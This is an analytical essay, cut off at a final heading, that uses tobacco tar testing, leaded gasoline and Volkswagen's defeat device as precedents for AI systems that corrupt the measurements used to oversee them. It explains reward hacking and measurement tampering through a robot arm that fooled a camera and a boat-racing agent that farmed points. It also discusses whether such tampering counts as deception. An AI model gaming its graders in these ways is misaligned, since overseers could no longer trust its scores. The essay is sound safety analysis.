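# Deliberate deception or selection pressure: tobacco, leaded gasoline and Volkswagen as precedents for AI systems that corrupt oversight

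## The question, the three cases and the terms

Cigarette manufacturers, makers of leaded gasoline and the German carmaker Volkswagen all sold harmful products for years while the measurements that should have exposed the harm gave reassuring results. The companies influenced those measurements, and people still disagree about whether anyone planned the outcome. Some think executives and engineers knew the truth and set out to hide it. Others think sales targets, deadlines and research funding rewarded whatever produced a good reading, so false readings built up without a plan. The dispute interests AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good scores, and a system trained this way might come to corrupt the tests people use to check it.

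Even a full trial has not ended the disagreement. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment that the large US cigarette companies had defrauded smokers for decades. The nine-month trial had included 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. The appeals judges accepted the trial court's conclusion that chief executives and other senior officials made or approved statements they knew to be false or misleading. One of the losing companies, R.J. Reynolds (2010), then told the Supreme Court in a petition about the same judgment that nobody had alleged or found that any individual said something he believed to be false, or had the specific intent to defraud.

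### The three cases

In the 1950s, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette manufacturers began to lower the tar yields of their products. A machine measured those yields by smoking cigarettes under a fixed protocol, which the Federal Trade Commission later specified. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), the machine's tar readings fell by more than 60 percent over about fifty years, but the disease risks of smoking did not fall. Smokers want their usual dose of nicotine, so they draw harder or more often on a low-tar cigarette, which is called smoker compensation. Their lips and fingers also cover small air holes in the filter that stay open in the machine. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to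 tobacco as a whole, over 1.6 million of them among non-smokers. The number due to misleading tar figures, which led some smokers to change brands when they might have quit, is much harder to estimate.

Refiners first added lead to gasoline in 1923 to make engines run better. The measurement at issue was the amount of lead in people's blood and urine, together with a judgment about how much was normal. From the 1920s into the 1960s, most of the research came from an industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati. Its director, the physician Robert Kehoe, took the lead he found in people everywhere to be natural, and harmless below a certain threshold. His readings could be accurate and still mislead, because lead from human activity had already reached his comparison group. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that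 over 170 million living Americans had high exposure as young children. Duke University's *Lead Exposure in Last Century Shrank IQ Scores of Half of Americans* gives the collective loss as 824 million IQ points, or a little under five points each. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes the same team's later estimate of the damage to mental health, which combined records of children's blood lead, gasoline use and population. These totals come from models rather than from testing each person.

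Regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, describes software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, cars with the 2.0-liter engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, and those with the 3.0-liter engine up to nine times, which is a serious health concern. About 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had a defeat device, the legal term for a design element that weakens pollution control in normal driving without a permitted reason. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. What the software did is no longer in doubt, and somebody must have written it, but people still disagree about who knew,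 how senior they were, and how the engineers came to find it acceptable.

### A scale of mental states

Arguments about these cases tend to conflate different states of mind, which criminal lawyers distinguish more carefully. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes from the American Law Institute, defines four grades of blame: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Courts have added willful blindness, and psychology adds motivated reasoning, which the Code does not grade separately. These states of mind can be illustrated with a grocer whose scale reads heavy, so that his customers pay for more food than they take home.

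If he adjusted the scale so that customers would believe the false weight, he aims to deceive, and in the Code's terms he acts purposely because the result is his "conscious object". Suppose instead that he moved the scale onto a sloping counter to make room for a display. He doesn't want to fool anyone, but he sees that the readings are now too high and keeps selling. He knows that he is deceiving people, though that is not his aim. Under the Code, a person knowingly causes a result if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Deliberate deception means causing a false belief in someone while knowing that it is false and aiming to produce it, so only the grocer who adjusted the scale qualifies, though his customers would probably consider the two cases about equally bad.

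A grocer is willfully blind if he strongly suspects that his scale is wrong and turns the inspector away to avoid finding out. The US Supreme Court set out the test in the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to look for patents but did not mention the copying, and the lawyer found none that its fryer infringed. The Court held that a jury could treat this as knowledge of the patent.

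Recklessness is a lesser degree of fault. The reckless grocer has dropped his scale, realizes it may well be wrong, and goes on using it. He consciously disregards a substantial risk, but he does not think the error highly probable and does not try to stay ignorant.

Motivated reasoning means coming to believe something because it benefits you, without noticing that this is the reason. Here the grocer hears complaints, tells himself that customers always complain, and sincerely concludes that the scale is fine. If it had read light, he would have called a repairman the same day. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge "unless he actually believes that it does not exist", so a person who has sincerely convinced himself that a fact is false may not know it in the legal sense. He may still be negligent, which means failing to see a risk that a reasonable person would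 have seen. At the bottom of the range is the grocer who never thought about his scale's accuracy as it drifted over the years. Some such grocers are negligent too, while others are blameless.

Asking whether the companies' conduct was "conspiracy or incentives" considers only the two ends of this scale and leaves out the middle. It also treats the two as alternatives, though they often occur together. An executive who lies to protect sales is responding to an incentive as much as a colleague who has persuaded himself that the product is safe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) retells the story of French officials in colonial Hanoi who offered a reward for every rat tail in 1902. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats live. The bounty explains why they did it, but they also knew what they were doing. Conspiracy also requires several people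 to agree, whereas one engineer can cheat alone.

People in the same company can be at different points on the scale. In a hypothetical cigarette firm, an engineer puts the air holes where he knows smokers' lips will cover them. The research director decides against a study that would show how much tar smokers really take in. A brand manager has convinced himself that a lower tar figure must do some good, and the man who prints the packets has never thought about it. All of them contribute to the same false impression. The same person may also move along the scale over twenty years as the evidence grows.

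This creates a difficulty in court, because US fraud law requires specific intent, meaning that an identifiable person aimed to defraud. The cigarette companies objected that the trial judge had relied on a "collective intent" held by the firm but by no individual in it. The D.C. Circuit answered that a company's intent depends on the intent of the particular employees who made, ordered or approved the statement, and that the evidence was enough to infer that intent. Whether a company can ever intend a fraud that none of its employees intended is still contested.

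### Selection pressure and gradient training

Suppose that a town has a hundred grocers, who buy their scales from several suppliers. Each make of scale is off by a slightly different amount, and nobody checks. Shops whose scales read heavy earn a little more on every sale, so they are more likely to open a second branch, which they fit out with the same make. Shops whose scales read light are more likely to close. After some years most people in the town are overpaying, though no grocer meant to cheat them. Selection pressure is any process like this one that keeps and multiplies whatever scores well, whether or not anyone intends the result. It does not rule out intent, because a crooked grocer would also prosper in this town, and his method would spread as readily as an innocent fault.

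Developers of AI systems use a process of this kind on purpose. A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the model attempts a task, with some randomness in what it does, and a grader, which may be a person, a computer program or another model, scores the result. An algorithm then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would make high-scoring behavior more likely, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. This cycle repeats a great many times. Adjusting parameters in small steps that improve the score is called gradient training, and when the score comes from grading the model's own actions, it is called reinforcement learning. The comparison with the town of grocers is inexact because there is usually only one model, and training makes a way of behaving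 more common within that model rather than across a population of competitors.

Training adjusts a model's parameters only according to its score, so if a bad result looks good to the grader, training strengthens whatever produced it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball and was judged through a camera. It learned to place its hand between the lens and the ball, which looked like a grasp on camera. This could happen without any plan. Early in training the hand moves more or less at random, and a few of its positions happen to look like success. Those positions score better, so the parameters shift and the positions become more common.

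AI researchers call this reward hacking: a trained system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Reward hacking can happen without a false reading. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a spot where the boat could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. The points were real, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. The robot arm is an example of a narrower problem, measurement tampering, which means changing a measurement without changing the thing it should track. The arm changed the picture without moving the ball. Volkswagen's software fits this definition exactly. Ventilated cigarette filters fit it well, since the machine's reading fell much further than the smoker's dose. Leaded gasoline fits less closely,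 because the readings could be right and the problem was mostly the standard they were compared with.

The definition of measurement tampering does not refer to a mind, and deception is a stronger charge. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless present both Volkswagen and the robot arm as cases of deception, within a few paragraphs of each other. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which proposes definitions for European law, also discusses the arm as a deceptive system, although it defines deception by an AI system as an intentional act. Franklin and colleagues judge intent by behavior and do not require humanlike thought. On the account they draw on, a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will cause the outcome, and gains from it.

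The arm could have moved in other ways, and the movement it used gained a higher score. It is doubtful that the arm predicted what a viewer would see, since gradient training can produce the right movement without any such prediction inside the model. By a test that requires prediction, the arm may have tampered without deceiving. The same could be true of Volkswagen's software considered apart from the people who wrote it, though the arm's movement differs in that nobody wrote it.

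### Two separate questions

Letters, testimony and court findings can help establish what happened inside the companies, but they cannot settle what that history shows about trained AI systems. Two readers may agree that tobacco executives lied and still draw different lessons. One may think that deliberate lying is a poor guide to a system that has no executives and perhaps no beliefs, while the other may take it as a warning about AI systems capable enough to plan. Someone who attributes the Volkswagen affair to pressure on engineers could see a close parallel to training, or could object that those engineers, unlike a set of parameters, understood what an emissions test was for. Experiments on AI models can help decide between these readings, because researchers can change the grader, train the model again and see whether the tampering returns.

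## The view that the companies meant to deceive

Many historians of these industries, and the lawyers who prosecuted the cigarette companies, think that people inside the firms knew their products did harm and worked to keep everyone else from finding out. Robert Proctor's *Golden Holocaust* (2011) and Allan Brandt's *The Cigarette Century* (2007) make this case about tobacco. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz's *Deceit and Denial* (2002) makes it about the lead and plastics industries. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) follows a handful of scientists who disputed the evidence on smoking and also on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

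The historians and the prosecutors did not reach this view entirely independently. Both rely on internal documents that the companies had to hand over in lawsuits, and Brandt gave expert testimony (*Written Direct*) in the government's case against Philip Morris. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been.

### Private records and public statements

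The most direct argument compares a company's internal documents with its public statements. If the two conflict, somebody at the company probably knew that the public statement was false. It is harder to show that anyone wanted the public to believe it, so the most useful documents are those that state a purpose. For more than forty years the cigarette companies maintained that the link between smoking and disease was an open question. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Department of Justice's 2010 brief to the Supreme Court, quotes a senior Philip Morris executive as saying that this would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

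*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes another tobacco record that states aims, a 1989 planning document written for a major British-based company. The document showed that the companies knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labeling did not work. They promoted the codes anyway to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Their programs to discourage young people from smoking had a similar purpose.

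For leaded gasoline, the journalist Jamie Lincoln Kitman found that related companies told different audiences conflicting things about alcohol fuel. He wrote in The Nation that in October 1921 the General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley drove a car running on gasoline with 30 percent alcohol to a meeting of automotive engineers, and praised alcohol as a fuel that prevented knocking. Two months later Midgley discovered that a lead compound also prevented knocking, and General Motors went into the lead business with Standard Oil and Du Pont. In the 1930s American oilmen criticized alcohol fuels before Congress, while Standard Oil's partners in England advertised an alcohol blend as the most perfect motor fuel the world had ever known.

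This is good evidence that the companies knew of an alternative to lead, but weaker evidence that they lied. Advertising copy is a poor guide to what anyone believes, and different people praised alcohol in England and attacked it in Washington. The whole argument has the same problem, because a scientist's memo can contradict a publicist's press release without either person lying if the publicist never saw the memo. The tobacco prosecutors therefore focused on senior executives, who had good reason to know what their researchers had found.

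### Concealment

People who think their product is safe have little reason to destroy research about it, so concealment suggests that somebody knew there was something to hide. The trial court found that the cigarette companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. They also hid their part in research they did publish. According to the Department of Justice, they structured the Center for Indoor Air Research to "hide" the industry's involvement, and its influential papers on secondhand smoke did not mention the connection. Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco paid for it, and the industry's law firm ran it and handled the bills so that they would not be traced to the companies.

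These arrangements are deliberate deception even if everyone involved trusted the research. The people who set them up wanted readers to believe that the scientists were independent, and knew that this was false. Concealment is weaker evidence that they also knew secondhand smoke was dangerous. A lawyer may want a memo destroyed because one careless sentence could lose a lawsuit, whether or not the sentence is true. The D.C. Circuit noted evidence that the manufacturers were wary of doing their own research on secondhand smoke, partly because the results might be unfavorable. Someone who fears a result does not yet know it, so this looks more like willful blindness than lying.

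### Shared methods

In December 1953 the presidents of five rival cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm together. According to the evidence at trial, they agreed that no company would try to win customers by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others. Market incentives alone are a difficult way to explain this agreement, because a company that could claim to sell the safer cigarette stood to take customers from its rivals. The executives understood this, and the Department of Justice quoted an internal warning from the Tobacco Institute, their joint public relations body, that the whole industry would be vulnerable if any member acted out of self-interest, particularly in its advertising. The companies certainly planned to act together, although the agreement did not hold completely and they later used low-tar brands to reassure worried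 smokers.

Oreskes and Conway extend the argument beyond tobacco. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026) cites them for the view that others copied the tobacco industry's methods, which included paying for studies that would contradict the evidence, hiring well-known scientists and calling for more research. Some of the same people took part in more than one dispute. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a medical research program for R.J. Reynolds and later helped found an institute that disputed climate science. If the same advisers bring the same methods to one product after another, the doubt is unlikely to have arisen by chance each time.

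Historians disagree about where the methods came from. Kitman thought that the makers of leaded gasoline had provided the model for tobacco. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) traces many of them to the sugar industry and holds that they passed directly to the cigarette companies. Part of the evidence is that Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of a research foundation that sugar producers set up in 1943, joined the tobacco industry's new research committee in 1954. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* concludes only that Hockett was in a position to pass on what he had learned.

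Proof that one industry took its methods from another would not be enough to establish the playbook thesis. A company can copy a method because it works, without knowing that its own product is harmful. Companies facing the same threat may also arrive at the same response independently. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accepts that tobacco's methods spread to other industries. He also accuses AI executives of playing up future catastrophes to distract lawmakers from present harms, which is a disputed claim. He writes that they might have agreed on this in a secret meeting, but more likely they saw that the message was powerful and pressed ahead. Oreskes and Conway think that Seitz and his colleagues acted largely out of hostility to government regulation, and people with strong political convictions may believe what they say.

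The case for deliberate deception is stronger when an industry reuses its strategies. In a chapter on secondhand smoke, the European Environment Agency describes how, from the 1970s, the tobacco industry used strategies much like those it had used on smoking in the 1950s. By then the companies had seen the evidence against smoking grow stronger, so they had much less excuse for thinking they were only correcting bad science.

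### Whether a company can intend to deceive

People on all sides of this debate write that "the industry knew" or that "Volkswagen cheated". The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that such sentences can be literally true. A company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for when a decision counts as the company's own. French imagined three executives at Gulf Oil who read reports from their subordinates and vote to join a uranium cartel. Each may have a private reason, such as hoping for a promotion, but if the decision follows company policy, the company has joined for the reason given in that policy. On this view, a cigarette company intended to deceive if its approved policy was to deceive. Somebody had to approve that policy, though, so usually at least one person is guilty too.

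Christian List and Philip Pettit went further in *Group Agency* (2011) and showed that a group can reach a judgment that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors are considering an advertisement that will deceive people only if readers take it as a health claim, the claim is false, and readers believe it. Each director doubts a different one of these points.

| | Readers will see a health claim | The claim is false | Readers will believe it | The advertisement will deceive |
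|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the conclusion, it decides unanimously that the advertisement is harmless, but if it votes on each point and accepts whatever follows, it is committed to the view that the advertisement will deceive people. A board that used the second procedure and then ran the advertisement would, in a sense, have knowingly deceived its customers, although no director thought anyone would be deceived. To show that the board also aimed to deceive them, one would have to show that it made a further decision to run the advertisement for that reason.

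So a group can probably intend something that none of its members intends, but only in strange circumstances. Any director who read the minutes and put the three votes together would see what the board had concluded, and if he then let the advertisement run, he would share the blame.

The cigarette companies objected to a cruder idea of "collective intent". Their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* described its basis as "collective knowledge", the sum of facts known to different employees who may never have spoken to each other. Neither French's theory nor List and Pettit's supports this, because both require a procedure that turns the views of individuals into a decision of the company. The appeals court shared the companies' doubts but did not decide the point. The prosecutors' case can succeed without any theory of group minds because it rests on individual executives.

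### Whether so many people could keep a secret

A common objection is that large conspiracies leak. Belle Waring raised it in *Conspiracy Theory*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, within a week of the Volkswagen news (Waring, 2015). She had always believed that complex and dangerous conspiracies involving many people don't happen. Each extra person reduces everyone's gain from the scheme and adds another chance that someone will talk. Yet Volkswagen's software seemed to need many people, including some at the top, and nobody had talked.

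The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on this objection. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, was mainly interested in claims such as the faking of the moon landings, which he assumed would have required the silence of all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. He supposed that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year. If N people know, and that number stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

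L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that everyone stays silent for a year, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person talks. The formula treats that chance as a steady yearly rate.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million per year to about 245 in a million. If 300 people knew about Volkswagen's software for nine years, roughly as long as the secret lasted, the chance of a leak is about 0.12 percent a year and 1.1 percent overall with the lowest estimate, and about 7 percent a year and 47 percent overall with the highest. For 300 people keeping a secret for forty years, as in the tobacco case,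 the overall chance ranges from 5 to 94 percent. The model therefore makes a faked moon landing very unlikely, but it can't rule out a conspiracy of a few hundred people.

The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. In its formula for groups that shrink as members die, the chance that the secret had already come out rose for a while and then fell. The commenter nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this chance cannot fall. Grimes fixed the mistake in *Correction* (2016) by adding up the changing yearly rate over time, and restated the corrected version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). The formula for a constant number of people did not change. Its yearly rate can never exceed one, which hardly matters for 300 people but would give even a secret shared by a million people prone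 to gossip a 37 percent chance of lasting a year.

The estimates of p are a more serious weakness. They rest on only three cases, all of which came to light, and leaving out secrets that people kept successfully would make p too high. But Grimes also deliberately overcounted the people involved, for example by including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, which makes p too low. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret, since the doctors published their findings in medical journals for decades before the general public heard about it in 1972 and was appalled.

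A fixed p also leaves out people's reasons for talking. One commenter on Waring's post mentioned Bletchley Park, where some 10,000 British wartime codebreaking staff kept their work secret for about thirty years. Even with Grimes's lowest value of p, the chance of a leak would have been 70 percent. Another commenter replied that the codebreakers had the law and the government behind them. The philosopher Charles Pigden describes this difference by calling a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by betraying it, as M R. X. Dentith explains in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022). Dentith adds that these losses and gains can change over time, so silence is only weak evidence that there was nothing to tell. A Volkswagen engineer who spoke up could expect to lose his job and would have had to admit his own part in the cheating.

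Several commenters thought Waring had overestimated how many people were involved. A car may need a test mode for innocent reasons, because only the front wheels turn on a test bench and this can confuse the braking computer. A few programmers could then have misused that mode while their managers heard only that the emissions problem was solved. Others found this hard to believe. Rival carmakers were adding equipment to clean their diesel exhaust while Volkswagen said it had a better engine, and hundreds of engineers could have seen that such an engine could not do what the company claimed.

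Another suggestion was that there was no secret to keep, because everyone in the industry believed that everyone cheated on the tests. Nobody would then have had to work at staying silent, and anyone who could understand a careless remark would already have taken cheating for granted. This explains the lack of a whistleblower better than the small size of the team does, and it makes the affair look less like a plot. It does not make the engineers innocent, because they would still have known that regulators were relying on false readings.

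## The view that incentives and selection corrupted the measurements

If every engineer in an industry assumes that everyone cheats, they can start cheating without a plot. Some sociologists, psychologists, economists and philosophers of science go further and describe how an organization can come to depend on false readings that nobody decided to produce. Their explanations require only that favorable readings help people get ahead and that people rarely face consequences for wrong ones, not that anyone involved be unusually honest or foolish.

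### Small departures that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded soon after launch on January 28, 1986. Hours earlier, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned that the cold could affect the rubber O-ring seals inside them. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) rejected the view, reached by a presidential commission and the press, that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly overridden the engineers. She told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were actions "completely consistent with NASA rules".

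The change took years. Engineers who found a problem with the O-rings worked out the cause and fixed it, for example by adding a heat-resistant putty. Hond's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) explains that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the next warning less alarming. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a rule against launching below 53°F weakened into the view that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), which summarizes Vaughan's book for health care workers, adds that people at NASA minimized or explained away unwelcome test results, and that separate groups did not share what they knew.

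This could happen in an emissions laboratory. If the rules let technicians warm up the engine before a test, they might warm it a little longer than usual one year and also pump the tires harder the next. Each change would seem small because they would compare it with the previous year's practice rather than with the purpose of the test. A new recruit would then learn all of this as the normal way to test a car. The writer Paul Kedrosky has applied Vaughan's idea to Volkswagen.

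Vaughan's case differs from the company cases because losing a shuttle was a disaster for NASA itself. Its managers had every reason to want the right answer and still got it wrong, which makes it more plausible that a company would drift into error when its customers bear the harm. But a company that profits from a false reading has a reason to let a known danger continue, and NASA's managers had none, so evidence that NASA made an honest mistake is only weak evidence that a company did.

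### Believing what it pays to believe

Motivated reasoning can corrupt a measurement even when every reading is genuine. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for a made-up enzyme condition, using a paper strip that never changed color. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the condition. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

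A company laboratory with the same habit would produce false reassurance without falsifying anything. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous product 80 percent of the time and passes it the other 20 percent. If the staff repeat every alarming test once and accept the second result, the product passes 36 percent of the time. If they allow up to two repeats and stop at the first pass, it passes 49 percent of the time. They may sincerely think they are being careful, since checking a surprising result is usually good practice, but they make the mistake of not checking the welcome results too.

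In 2004 the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described a related process they called ethical fading, in which a person making a decision stops seeing its moral side and sees only a business or engineering problem. In an earlier experiment they had asked people to play factory managers whose industry had agreed to limit its pollution. When the managers faced a weak threat of inspection and a small fine, they kept to the agreement less than when they faced no penalty, and more of them saw the choice as a business decision. Inside a company, the question "Is this safe?" can become "How do we get the number down by March?", and an engineer can answer the second well without considering the first.

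Ethical fading excuses less than motivated reasoning does. Someone who has talked himself into believing that a product is safe holds a false belief, but an engineer whose sense of right and wrong has faded may know that the test result does not match what happens on the road, without it occurring to him that he is misleading anyone. Under the Model Penal Code, he may still be acting knowingly. Fading helps explain how ordinary people come to deceive others, but it is not evidence that no deception took place.

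### Firms that survive without knowing why

Markets can spread a profitable practice even if nobody understands why it is profitable. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists did not need to assume that firms calculate how to maximize profits. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one road. Before long only the travelers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might credit them with good planning. If the stations moved to another road, some of the stranded travelers would set off again, although none had changed route.

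A long record of success doesn't prove foresight either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the two players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and one player in each would have been ahead the whole time by chance.

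Suppose a dozen companies make gas heaters, and an inspector measures carbon monoxide with a sensor one meter in front of each heater. The companies choose their front grilles for looks, and one grille happens to send the fumes upward, over the sensor. Its maker gets the best safety rating and sells the most heaters. The others copy the grille, along with the color and the warranty, because they can't tell which feature brought the customers. Alchian expected firms to imitate each other in this way wherever they are uncertain, and he noted that a firm can innovate by accident when it copies a rival badly. After a few years most heaters pass the test easily, but the air in people's homes is no safer.

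The argument has two limits. First, an engineer will probably notice eventually where the fumes go, and if the company keeps the grille after that, somebody knows what it does. Second, Alchian distinguished the chance that a practice appears from the chance that it survives. A grille that deflects fumes could easily appear by accident, but a computer program that recognizes an official test and changes how the engine runs could not. Selection may therefore explain why such a program lasted or spread, but not why somebody wrote it. Alchian wrote that he was not arguing that people have no purposes, and that foresight and motives were sufficient for success but not necessary.

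### Choosing among honest researchers

A similar process can work on scientists. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so doctors thought drugs that suppressed it would save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make the problem worse. His group gave them only to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients died, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, judged the drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks.

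Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker test. With that money, these researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quicker test became the usual one even among scientists without industry funding. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. The companies had changed the balance of the field without changing the minds of the researchers they funded. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

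An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose researchers publish 100 studies a year of a harmful product. Eighty use sensitive methods, which find the harm 60 percent of the time. The other 20 use less sensitive methods, which find it 20 percent of the time. A sponsor then pays the second group to double its output three times.

| | Sensitive studies | Less sensitive studies | Total | Studies reporting harm | Share reporting harm |
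|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| After one doubling | 80 | 40 | 120 | 56 | 47% |
| After two | 80 | 80 | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| After three | 80 | 160 | 240 | 80 | 33% |

A reader who counts studies would at first think that most find harm, and later that two thirds do not, although nobody falsified anything and the number of studies reporting harm rose from 52 to 80. A reader who sorted the studies by method would not be misled, because the two rates of 60 and 20 percent never changed. But that reader would have to know which methods were sensitive, and scientists often disagree about this.

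Holman and Bruner built a model in which the effect can also sustain itself. In it, 20 researchers choose between treatment A, which succeeds 50 percent of the time, and treatment B, which succeeds 45 percent of the time. In the heart example, A means leaving the patient alone and B means giving the drug. In each round, each researcher tests whichever treatment they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They do this by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Funding does not change what any researcher concludes from a given set of results.

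The researchers measure success in different ways, so one may record B succeeding 49 percent of the time and another 41 percent. The model draws these personal rates at random from a bell curve around the true rate, and a wider curve stands for a field with more varied methods. Researchers also differ in output, from 50 to 100 trials a round. In each round there is a 2 percent chance that one of them leaves. A newcomer then takes the empty place and copies the methods of an existing researcher, k, with probability

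P(k) = E_k / ΣE_n

where E_k is the number of trials k runs in a round and ΣE_n is the total for all the researchers whom the newcomer could copy. The company pays for F extra trials a round by any researcher whose methods make B look better than it really is by more than a threshold, T.

Suppose the 19 remaining researchers each run 75 trials. Each has a 5.3 percent chance of passing on his methods to the newcomer. If the company pays for 100 more trials by one of them, his chance rises to 11.5 percent and everyone else's falls to 4.9 percent. A newcomer who adopts the funded researcher's methods will keep using them even if the company later withdraws its money.

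In the simulations, the community sometimes settled on the worse treatment even without a company, and this became more likely as methods grew more varied. Company funding made it more likely still, and larger grants had a larger effect. Funding had no such effect if everyone measured success in the same way, because the company then had no reason to prefer one researcher over another. A public agency that supported the most productive researchers made matters worse, since some of them were productive only because the company was paying them. The agency helped when it ignored company-funded trials in choosing whom to support. The model shows that a company could bias a field of honest scientists in this way, but its numbers do not come from any real field, so it cannot show how often this happens.

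### Poor methods without a sponsor

Science can also go wrong with no company involved. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, modeled 100 laboratories that never cheat and compete to publish. Positive results on new questions always get published and negative ones never do. One in ten of the new ideas that the laboratories test is true. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of confirming a true idea, and a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Its chance of wrongly confirming a false idea is

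α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and its chance of starting a new study in a given period is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

so careful laboratories make fewer mistakes but work more slowly. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a successful laboratory with small random changes.

A laboratory with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75 wrongly confirms 5 percent of false ideas, and 36 percent of its published findings are wrong. A second laboratory with the same power but an effort of 15 wrongly confirms 20 percent of false ideas, and 69 percent of its published findings are wrong. But the second laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many papers, so others are more likely to copy it. In the simulations, effort kept falling and false findings increased. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were attempts to repeat earlier work and the original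 laboratory's penalty for a failed repeat was 100 times its reward for the finding. Some careless laboratories were never caught, and these were the most successful.

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period even though statisticians had complained about it since 1962. Smaldino and McElreath accept that some researchers may have deliberately chosen weak methods to advance their careers, and think the truth is probably a mixture of deliberate choice and selection.

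This model supports the view that measurements can be corrupted without a plan better than Holman and Bruner's does, because nobody in it chooses which scientists to reward for their conclusions. However, it predicts errors in the wrong direction for the company cases. If journals prefer positive results, careless researchers will report too many harms, but a cigarette company needs them to report too few. For that to happen, somebody has to reward studies that find no harm, and in practice that is usually a sponsor.

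### A sponsor who knows

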